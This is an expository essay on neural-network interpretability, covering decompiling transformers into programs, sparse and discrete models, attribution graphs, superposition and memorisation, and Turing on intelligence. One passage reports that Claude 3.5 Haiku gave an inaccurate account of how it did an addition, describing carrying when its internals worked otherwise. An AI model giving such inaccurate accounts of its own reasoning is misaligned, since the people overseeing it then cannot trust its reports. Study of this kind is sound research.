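The translated program gives each term in a transformer's sums its own variable. At each position, the transformer adds a list of numbers for the symbol to a list for its place in the text, and later layers add more. The sum alone doesn't show how much of each entry came from each source. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it can be multiplied out like (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. One head in the first layer therefore becomes four `select` lines, which match symbols with symbols, symbols with places, places with symbols, and places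 with places.

Each line of the program has a grid of weights calculated from the network's original weights. With 26 letters, the symbol-to-symbol grid is 26 by 26, and a single entry gives how strongly, for example, an m attends to an e. The grid is this size whether the network's internal lists are 16 or 256 numbers long. A person can read it because its rows and columns are letters rather than unlabeled units.

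Multiplying out fails if a step combines the contributions in a way that sums can't express. One such step is layer normalisation, which is related to the rescaling step in microgpt. It subtracts the list's average and divides by its spread, which depends on all the contributions at once. The proof that the translation is exact therefore assumes that a fixed divisor would give the same outputs, which is at best approximately true in a trained network. Huang and colleagues train the fixed divisors to match the original as closely as possible, then check whether the network still behaves the same.

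The result is far too long to read. For a transformer with four layers of four heads each, the complete program has 16,201,616 lines. It starts with two variables, for symbol and place. In the first layer, each head adds a version of every variable, which brings the total to ten, and giving each of these its own element-wise function doubles that to 20. Every layer multiplies the count by ten in this way, so 2,000 variables enter the fourth. Each of that layer's four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which makes 4 × 2,000 × 2,000, or 16 million, lines.

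### Pruning by causal tests

Huang and colleagues find the lines that matter by attaching an adjustable gate to each connection. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant, which carries no information about the input. If the outputs barely change, the connection is unnecessary. An optimiser adjusts all the gates together, balancing changes in the output against the number of connections left open. The method starts with whole components, then moves on to individual paths and pairs of variables, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

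The method then tries to replace each remaining grid or function with a primitive, a simple operation from a library. One primitive selects positions where the symbols are equal, another selects the position just before the current one, and another keeps only the largest entry in a list. The method keeps a replacement only if the program still matches the network closely enough. In the final programs, primitives replaced about a third of the `select` and `project` operations and about a fifth of the element-wise functions. For the rest, the method simplifies the grids where it can, and a person has to interpret them by looking at them.

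This is decompilation in the sense used here, since the program's lines come from paths in the network and are kept because interfering with those paths changes the network's output. However, the constants, the divisors and some of the remaining functions are fitted to make the program agree with the network, so agreement on the test inputs is slightly weaker evidence than it would be for a program read directly from the weights.

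### Three lines for the most frequent symbol

The 16-million-line program belonged to a network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. After pruning, three lines remained. In slightly simplified notation, they amount to this:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

Suppose the input is "babcb", with one marker at the start and another at the end. At each position, `token` holds a list with a 1 for the symbol there and a 0 for every other symbol. The empty brackets mean that no `select` line was left, so `aggregate` averages these lists, weighting all positions equally. Three of the seven positions hold a b, so the entry for b in `a1` is 3/7, or 0.43. The entries for a, c and the two markers are 0.14 each. The second line uses these entries directly as scores for the answer, and softmax gives b the highest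 probability.

The network takes a tally using a single averaging step, although it had four layers and sixteen heads available. A one-layer network for the same task was first translated into 56 lines of code, which were then simplified to an equivalent program. Ten more one-layer networks, trained from different random starting weights, also all reduced to a single program, although pruning had left seven different arrangements of connections.

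The network copies a string with no repeated symbols in two steps. First, it records at each position the symbol that came just before. Then, to continue the copy, it finds the position whose recorded symbol matches the one it has just written, and outputs the symbol at that position. In the string 14, 23, 6, 9, the position holding 6 has 23 recorded, so after writing 23 the network writes 6. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would match, and the method could not determine which one to use.

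One network had to predict which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The rule depends on the number of brackets still open, but an average over the positions gives only each symbol's share. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. The program therefore allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After four opening brackets, for example, those brackets hold 4/5 of the positions and the marker holds 1/5. Both sides of the comparison equal 4/5, so the program does not allow a fifth.

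### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested on up to 150. They counted a network as generalising if it was still at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs, and a decompilation as successful if some short program reached the 90% match accuracy described in the first section. For each task they kept the network that generalised best:

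| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

They conclude that networks which generalise to longer inputs often do so because they run a simple program. The eight successes are good evidence for this. The three algorithmic failures add less evidence than they appear to, because two of those networks had not mastered the task even at the lengths they trained on, and extraction cannot recover a general method that a network has not learned. The network for binary addition was right half the time, and the one that had to say whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s was right 93.9% of the time.

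Six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer strings provide a better comparison. When Huang and colleagues looked only for programs that matched these networks up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. A network can therefore answer almost perfectly over a range of inputs without running any short program that this method can find.

A failed extraction doesn't show whether the network runs a short program that the method can't find. All five formal-language failures in the generalising group broke the assumption about layer normalisation. One of those networks had a single layer with a single head and recognised repetitions of "abab" without error at every length tested. A tiny finite-state machine describes that language completely, and the network may do something equally simple in a way that the dialect doesn't capture.

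Different starting weights also changed the outcome. One task was to copy strings in which symbols could recur but no adjacent pair of symbols did. All ten networks trained for it generalised, and the method decompiled seven of them into four different programs. For another task, it decompiled two of ten networks, although none of the ten met the standard for generalising. Despite these exceptions, the link between generalising and having a readable program is strong in these experiments.

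### Networks built to be readable

Some researchers restrict the network before training so that a program is easy to read off afterwards. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) is an early example for transformers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) says this method forces the network to make discrete choices among a limited set of values, and a fixed procedure then translates the trained network into a program.

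Zhang and colleagues built on this with the Discrete Transformer. An ordinary transformer can store several concepts in overlapping combinations of the same units, which is called superposition. The Discrete Transformer instead stores each result as a separate number and never adds new results to old ones. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small block of units typically reads two numbers and produces one.

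Training can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice in small steps, so each choice starts as a weighted mix of the options. Softmax computes the weights from the options' scores, and a lower temperature puts more weight on the highest score. With two options scored 1 and 0, the weights are about 52% and 48% at temperature 10, while at temperature 0.1 the higher-scoring option gets more than 99.99%. Zhang and colleagues lower the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training, and by the end each choice has nearly all its weight on one option.

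Extraction is then fairly mechanical. For each attention head, a program tests whether the head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each block of units, a search tool tries formulas until one fits the recorded inputs and outputs. The method then works back from the output, substituting each formula into the next.

The raw code for the exclusive or of the current bit x and the previous bit p is full of decimals such as 3.57 and −0.41. Multiplying it out and rounding gives x + p − 2xp, which is correct for all four binary inputs. This algorithm differs from those of the two XOR networks in the first section. At (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives 0.5, while those networks output 1 and 0.

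After rounding, the extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They also closely matched the continuous values in five tasks, such as the height of a falling object. The choice of tasks favoured the method somewhat, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their formula search couldn't express.

The paper acknowledges that the Discrete Transformer trades expressive power for readability. A head that copies from a single position can't average over the whole string, so computations that combine many positions may need more layers as the string gets longer. For example, an ordinary transformer finds the most frequent symbol with one averaging step, which the Discrete Transformer lacks.

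The restriction can also change which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, the Discrete Transformer usually learned to take the previous number and add ReLU(current − previous), the amount, if any, by which the current number exceeds it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the blocks that do arithmetic, the network instead learned to use an attention head to select the larger number and copy it, which also gives the right answer. A program extracted from a readable network therefore doesn't show which method an ordinary transformer would have learned for the same task.

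## Why large language models have not become readable programs

Huang and colleagues decompiled small transformers that each did one task. A large language model uses billions of weights for thousands of tasks, and no one has turned one into a readable program. Researchers have recovered partial accounts of how a commercial model reached particular answers, and much fuller accounts of a few simple behaviours in small models that they trained to be readable. Going further is hard because models store concepts in overlapping form, they hold a great many facts, several explanations can fit the same network, and the search for the smallest explanation can take too long to be feasible.

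### Six concepts in four units

In the decompiled XOR program, the variable `both` did the job of a single unit, h2. Such matches are uncommon in a language model, where one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more concepts than a network has units. Suppose a model has four units and six concepts, and each concept switches on a different pair of units:

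| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copper | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Violins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No unit represents a single concept. Unit 1, for example, is on for Paris, tennis and sarcasm. A later unit can still detect Paris by computing max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1), which is 1 when Paris is the only active concept and 0 when any other concept is active alone. Similar formulas detect the other five concepts.

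The scheme fails when certain concepts are active together. A text about Paris in the rain switches on all four units, so all six detectors output 1. A text about tennis and violins would produce the same pattern. But most texts involve only a few of the concepts a model represents, so such confusions can be rare. The scheme also saves many units, because a thousand units have 499,500 pairs, each of which can stand for a concept.

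A real model has no such table. Each of its concepts can involve many units at different strengths, and anyone who wants one program variable per concept has to work out the table from the model's activity.

### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for doing this (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*). They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the layers of units in the original model. The transcoder's units are called features, and training penalises it for using many at once. For the example above, an ideal transcoder would have six features, one for each row of the table. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

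To explain one answer, they run the model on the prompt and fix its attention shares at their values from that run. They add a correction wherever the transcoder imitates the model inexactly, so that the patched network gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of contributions from earlier features. A feature with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and these contributions as arrows.

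Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An automatic step removes those with little influence on the answer, which often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People then group related features by hand to get a diagram that fits on a page.

The graph describes the patched network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The graph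 also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step method worked alongside a shortcut.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because everyone knows what a readable program for it looks like. In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, some features respond to the rough size of the two numbers and lead to features for "the sum is near 92". Others respond only to the last digits, 6 and 9, and lead to features for "the sum ends in 5". The answer 95 gets support from both because it is near 92 and ends in 5. The graph shows no carrying of digits.

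As a program, the method looks roughly like this:

```
def add(a, b):
    rough = about(a) + about(b)             # near 92
    last  = table[last_digit(a), last_digit(b)]   # 6 and 9 give 5
    return the number ending in last that is closest to rough
```

The table in the third line is needed because a single unit cannot detect a sum such as 5 directly. Suppose a unit was on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Before the ReLU, its total is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second plus a constant. The totals for (1, 4) and (2, 3) therefore have the same sum as the totals for (1, 3) and (2, 4), since both pairs use the same four contributions. If the first two totals are positive, at least one of the others must be too, so the unit also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network's intermediate step is a set of features that respond to particular combinations, such as one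 number ending in 6 and the other in 9.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2, so this pattern doesn't always hold. The model is also messier than the short program above. Ameisen and colleagues describe "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program", and their full graph has a third path of intermediate precision.

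Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the graph for this conversation contained the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. Asking a model for its algorithm is therefore not a way to extract it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

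### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and the researchers warn that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some of the gap comes from the transcoder. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the layers of units in an 18-layer test model with the transcoder, without any corrections, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the match is probably better on ordinary text. On a request for malicious code written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction rather than a feature, and they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

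Attention was a bigger omission. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, because the method holds the attention shares fixed. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers added attention to the graphs in an extension published on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They were then able to confirm some explanations they could only guess at before, though they still list many open questions about attention.

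Each graph also covers only one prompt, while a program has to handle all of them. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that most connections between the features made sense in general. Interpreting the connections was much harder outside such a narrow domain. Features that never occur together can still have strong connections because they share the same units, and these meaningless connections make it hard to find the ones that matter.

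Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since replicated and extended the method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the slow work of grouping and labelling features, for which the original team had found no adequate automatic method. The labels are useful, but the automation does not make the graphs more complete. It was tested on one model and a limited set of tasks, including 15 reference graphs, and its grouping ignores where each feature occurs in the model and the prompt.

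### Training models with few connections

Researchers can limit how tangled a model becomes during training, instead of untangling it afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

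They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones they found in ordinary "dense" models that predict text equally well.

In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is positive on any quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. Freezing everything outside the circuit left the model able to do the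 task, and removing the circuit's nodes severely damaged its performance.

The circuit for nested lists was accurate enough that researchers could use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat one with one. To choose, it averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens would give 0.1, and a nested list with two would give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. But if the nested list ran to 100 tokens, its average would fall to 0.02, and the model would close it as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the model made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability did too, which is some evidence that they count brackets in a similar way.

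Sparse models have more readable circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

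The three circuits they worked through by hand looked simple, and each took about a day. In harder tasks, concepts were still somewhat spread across nodes that also did other jobs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models tested.

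A sparse model might also help researchers understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its internal values into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

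### Facts that no program can shorten

Even a model with no superposition might not reduce to a short program, because it may have memorised things that follow no pattern. For example, a directory of a million random seven-digit phone numbers holds about 2.9 megabytes of information, since each number has ten million possibilities and takes about 23 bits to specify. A program that returns every number correctly can't be much shorter than that.

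There are 2^N strings of N bits but fewer than 2^N programs shorter than N bits, so some strings have no shorter program. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A shorter program can produce a table of sums because the entries follow a rule, unlike a list of unrelated facts.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much patternless data a transformer can hold. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which the models could only memorize. With 1,024 equally likely tokens, specifying one takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, only 1 bit of uncertainty is left, so the model has stored the other 9. They added up the stored bits over the whole dataset and repeated this with larger datasets until the total stopped rising.

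The amount of data stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no additional data. At 3.6 bits each, a billion weights could hold about 450 megabytes, or some 150,000 pages of plain text. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the table of results has under seven million weights.

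The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the same approach with random labels and a different family of small transformers, and reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. At that rate, a billion weights would hold about 100 megabytes. Both figures measure how much random data a model can memorize, not how many unrelated facts a deployed model holds.

A deployed model must rely largely on patterns. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text is about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the text. In their experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace those passages with general patterns.

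A program that stores many facts has to be long, but it can still be readable. People can understand a phone directory and the procedure for looking up a name without reading every entry. If the facts a language model stores, such as state capitals, could be cleanly separated from its methods for using them, the program could be a few pages of logic and an enormous table. Whether they can be separated is an open question, and superposition makes it hard to check, because the same weights may both store the facts and carry out the methods.

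### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for one tiny XOR network, and research on large models has already produced competing descriptions of how they add. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for waves in the way language models represent numbers, and their results fit the clock method, in which a network adds by rotating around circles. Ameisen and colleagues discuss this work, but their own attribution graphs show features for rough sizes and last digits instead.

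The two accounts overlap, since a number's last digit can be treated as one of ten positions on a circle. But some important features, such as one for answers that start with 95, don't fit a wave description. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their features may be artefacts of the method, and that there may be a simpler way to divide up the computation.

A transcoder trained to imitate a network can even match the network's outputs while using a different mechanism. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread shows this with a network that computes absolute values with two units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If the input 3 came up constantly in training, the transcoder could reserve a feature for outputting 3 when the input is 3. The original network has no corresponding feature.

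*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, from 2026, identifies a more worrying error, in which the transcoder replaces a calculation in several steps with a sum of one-step calculations. The researchers found it in a small logical network whose workings they knew. In the Dallas example, the transcoder would connect Dallas directly to Austin even if the model had worked out Texas first. The training penalty can encourage this because it favors explanations that use few features. The paper offers only preliminary evidence that this error occurs in real language models.

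Interventions can rule out some of the alternative explanations. If the model had only gone straight from Dallas to Austin, replacing its representation of Texas with that of California should not have produced Sacramento. But each test rules out only the explanations that predict a different result from the one observed, and the remaining explanations may still predict different outputs for untested inputs.

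### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Suppose a model has 1,000 nodes and someone suspects that 12 of them are enough for a task. There are about 2 × 10^27 ways to choose those 12. Testing every choice, at a billion per second, would take around 60 billion years.

A cleverer search might avoid testing them all, but there is good reason to think that no method can always do so. ReLU units can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. Any logical formula can be built from these two operations and therefore written as a network. Suppose we want the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of that network that gives the same answer on every input. If the formula is never true, the network always outputs 0, and the smallest circuit is empty. We could therefore use any method guaranteed to find smallest circuits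 to determine whether a given formula can ever be true.

This is the satisfiability problem, one of the most studied in computer science. With every known method, the time needed for some formulas grows exponentially with their length, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists. Searching all possible programs, rather than parts of the network, is even harder. Morris and colleagues note that the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can find it in every case.

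The natural reply is that these results concern the worst case, such as formulas designed to be difficult, which training doesn't aim to produce. A reader also doesn't need the smallest possible circuit, only a small one. The pruning method used by Gao and colleagues isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, and they sometimes had to remove leftover nodes by hand, but it still reduced the circuit for the quotation-mark task to 12 nodes. Checking agreement on typical inputs is also much easier than checking it on all inputs.

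That reply is convincing for the tasks researchers have tried, but they picked most of these for being simple, so it may not hold for harder ones.

### Two expectations

Researchers disagree about what better tools would find. Some expect that large models contain many small readable programs hidden by superposition. Gao and colleagues consider it plausible that sparse and dense models of all sizes share the same basic circuits. Their long-list trick worked on both kinds of model, which fits this view.

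Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses its addition features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature looks like a subroutine that different parts of a program can call, although the researchers could not explain how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

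The other expectation is that much of a large model's competence has no short description. Gao and colleagues raise this possibility too, writing that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. Astra scored poorly when it had to write a digit recogniser without seeing any images, which also suggests that some skills are hard to state as rules.

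Strong support for the first view would need tests on behaviours chosen at random from what an ordinary large model does, rather than ones that looked easy. Researchers would extract a program for each behaviour, use it to predict the model's answers on unfamiliar inputs, and confirm its steps by interfering with them in the model. They would also have to show that the programs together account for most of the model's performance. If a modest collection of them, with a separate table of facts, could do this, the first view would be right. A thousand readable circuits that together explained 2% of the performance would not be enough.

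The second view is harder to establish. The counting argument shows that most strings have no short program, but it doesn't identify which, and an extraction may fail only because the method is weak. The best evidence would come from using many methods to extract longer and longer programs for tasks that don't mainly test memory. If every method had to make the program much longer for each small gain in how accurately it matched the model, right up to programs about as large as the model itself, it would become reasonable to stop expecting a short one.

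Both views could hold for different abilities of the same model. Researchers have best explained the kinds of behaviour that have exact rules people wrote down long ago, such as adding two numbers or matching quotation marks. Judging whether a joke will offend someone has no such rules, and no one has yet extracted a circuit for it complete enough to test either view.

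## Why a machine seems less intelligent once its rules are known

Someone who watches Astra's Breakout network score 500 points may credit it with skill. A second viewer who has read the decompiled program knows that the network calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, and can predict each move. This viewer may feel there is nothing left to admire, even though both watched the same game. The mathematician Alan Turing described this kind of difference between observers in 1948.

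### Turing's two observers

In a report on machine intelligence for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing wrote that how intelligent something's behaviour seems depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. People feel little temptation to see intelligence in behaviour if they can explain and predict it, or if they see little plan behind it. So one man might consider an object intelligent while another does not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour". *Rethinking Turing’s test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes these remarks at length.

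The condition about a plan matters, because being hard to predict doesn't make something seem intelligent. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) describes a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It answered any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict a new answer from the earlier ones. Anyone who had the program could have worked out every answer. But few people would think it intelligent even without seeing the program, because its answers look random. Turing suggested that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the discipline of ordinary computation, without becoming random or getting stuck in repetitive loops.

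In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that as soon as one can see cause and effect at work in the brain, one regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. In his 1950 paper, he similarly compared the mind to an onion. People find an operation of the mind that they can explain mechanically, decide that it isn't the real mind, and strip it off like a skin. They then do the same with the next operation they find underneath, and if this goes on to the end, there may be nothing in the middle. Turing admitted that the comparison was a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

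Turing also expected that an intelligent machine would have to learn, and that its teacher would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In a talk from about 1951 he wanted to forbid the teacher any detailed knowledge of the workings. He even allowed that builders might be unable to describe how their machine worked, because they had built it largely by experiment. The same is largely true of the people who train neural networks today. Extraction tries to supply the missing knowledge, so on Turing's account a successful extraction should make a network seem less intelligent to an observer who had been impressed by it.

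Turing's own experience may be an exception. His 1948 report describes a "paper machine", a person who plays chess by following written rules. In the experiment he proposed, a weak player faces an opponent in another room, either another weak player or the paper machine, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had tried a version of this, and that anyone who plays against such a machine has the distinct sense of facing "something alive". He was working on chess rules of this kind at the time, so if he had this sense himself, he had it despite knowing the rules well.

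### Intelligence as a response-dependent concept

Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, thinks Turing used "emotional" in his heading as a technical term for what philosophers now call "response-dependent". Whether a response-dependent concept applies to something depends partly on how observers react to it. Colour is the usual example. On a response-dependent theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, so the wavelengths of light it reflects don't determine its colour on their own.

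Proudfoot's version for machines uses the imitation game from Turing's 1950 paper. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, on almost any subject, and has to say which is which. On her reading, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in this game. She says "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail. The words "in the actual world" exclude a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation, because its lookup table would be far too big to exist, like the table of 10^236 rows for small black-and-white images.

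She is arguing against the usual interpretation of Turing as a behaviourist. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block summarised the behaviourist view as the claim that intelligence is the disposition to give sensible verbal responses to whatever anyone says. On this view, learning a machine's rules has no bearing on whether it is intelligent, because it gives the same responses either way. An observer who learns the rules may stop seeing the machine as intelligent, but this changes only his opinion of it.

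Proudfoot has three objections to reading Turing's imitation game as a behaviourist test. First, the game is scored by the interrogator's mistakes, which may merely show that he is gullible, so it would be a roundabout and unreliable test of behaviour. Second, a behaviourist could simply set the machine some tasks, without deception or a hidden human rival. Third, in his 1948 remarks Turing treats intelligence as depending partly on the observer's state of mind, which a behaviourist would not do.

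A behaviourist can argue that, over many interrogators in the imitation game, the rate of mistakes is a usable measure of how humanlike the machine's answers are, even if some interrogators are gullible. Turing's 1948 remarks are harder to explain away, but when he wrote of a "temptation to imagine intelligence", he could have been reporting how people judge without endorsing it. The philosopher Peter Millican reads him this way and thinks he wanted people to guard against such reactions. Proudfoot replies that the interrogator in the game is supposed to imagine intelligence, and that it would be odd to build a criterion of thinking on a mistake.

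Turing may not have had a settled view. On both readings, people who learn a machine's rules tend to stop seeing it as intelligent. The readings differ on whether anyone's seeing or failing to see intelligence has any bearing on whether the machine is intelligent.

### Whose response counts

Suppose two engineers read the same decompiled program. One says it is a couple of thresholds and a table, and nothing in it deserves to be called intelligent. The other finds the solution elegant and calls it intelligent for that reason. Both can explain and predict everything the machine does, so Turing's remark about the man who has found out the rules doesn't explain why they disagree.

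The behaviourist can ignore both engineers and look at the machine's answers, but a response-dependent account relies on observers' responses and so must specify which observers are fit to judge. Turing specified an "average" interrogator, which Proudfoot takes to exclude experts on machines. In the 1952 discussion, Turing's colleague Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody may "go behind the scenes and criticise the method", and Turing agreed. This standard excludes the opinions of both engineers and of anyone else who has read a program extracted from the machine on trial.

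Reading a decompiled program could mean looking at a machine at the wrong level of detail to judge its intelligence. Blood looks red to the naked eye, but under a microscope much of it is a nearly clear liquid. Hardly anyone concludes that blood isn't red, because people don't normally judge colour through a microscope.

Either engineer might object to this comparison. People share a normal way of looking at colours because they all see by daylight, but it isn't obvious why not knowing the method should be the normal condition for judging intelligence. Teachers usually judge a pupil better after seeing how she reached her answer. Experts may be kept out of the game because they would recognise a machine by quirks unrelated to intelligence. That is a good reason to bar them from a guessing game, but a poor one for ignoring what they say about a program they have read. Proudfoot's criterion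 is compatible with this objection, since it gives only one sufficient condition for intelligence.

A vote wouldn't settle the engineers' disagreement either. Turing called it absurd to answer the question "Can machines think?" by a Gallup poll. His own game also produces statistics, but they measure how often people can tell a machine from a person, rather than what they already believe about machines. Each game counts once, however sure the interrogator is. Turing's benchmark was a version in which a man pretends to be a woman. If interrogators guess wrong in 30 out of 100 of those games, a machine does well if they guess wrong about it at least as often.

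The roboticist Rodney Brooks would perhaps let both engineers be right, since he has written that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer". Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing’s Three Senses of “Emotional”*, resists this conclusion. She says that not every observer is qualified, and that Turing made the properties of the object count as well. But her account doesn't settle a disagreement between two people whom the game disqualifies. The engineers may also be rating different things, one how hard the program is to follow and the other how hard it would have been to think of.

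### The claim after Turing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in the 1966 paper introducing his chatbot ELIZA that a program loses its magic once someone explains its workings plainly enough. Pamela McCorduck described a recurring pattern in *Machines Who Think*, her history of artificial intelligence: every time somebody worked out how to make a computer play good checkers or solve simple problems, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking" (quoted in Krašovec, 2025, *The AI effect today*). Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand a system they regard it as "just computation". The best-known slogan for this pattern, Tesler's theorem, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

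People often call all of these statements the AI effect, but they describe somewhat different things. Weizenbaum and Brooks described what happens when someone understands a program. McCorduck's critics reacted to a success, and may or may not have known how it was achieved. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, observed that successful AI innovations often grow into separate disciplines. A technique can lose the label "AI" that way without anyone changing their mind about whether it is intelligent. Some researchers also avoided the label during the periods of poor funding known as AI winters, because it had a bad reputation.

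Familiarity also makes machines seem less intelligent. Reading printed text was once a central problem in AI, and people now treat software that does it as ordinary engineering. Most users don't know how the software works, so learning its rules can't be why it stopped impressing them. People keep revising what they count as intelligence, but this history is weak evidence about why.

### Two ways to discount an ability

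People may discount an ability because a machine has it or because they know the method. These two possible reasons are easy to confuse because both usually apply, since somebody had to know a method to program the machine. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics said it relied on brute force. They knew that the player was a machine and roughly how it chose its moves, so it is unclear from their reaction which of these mattered.

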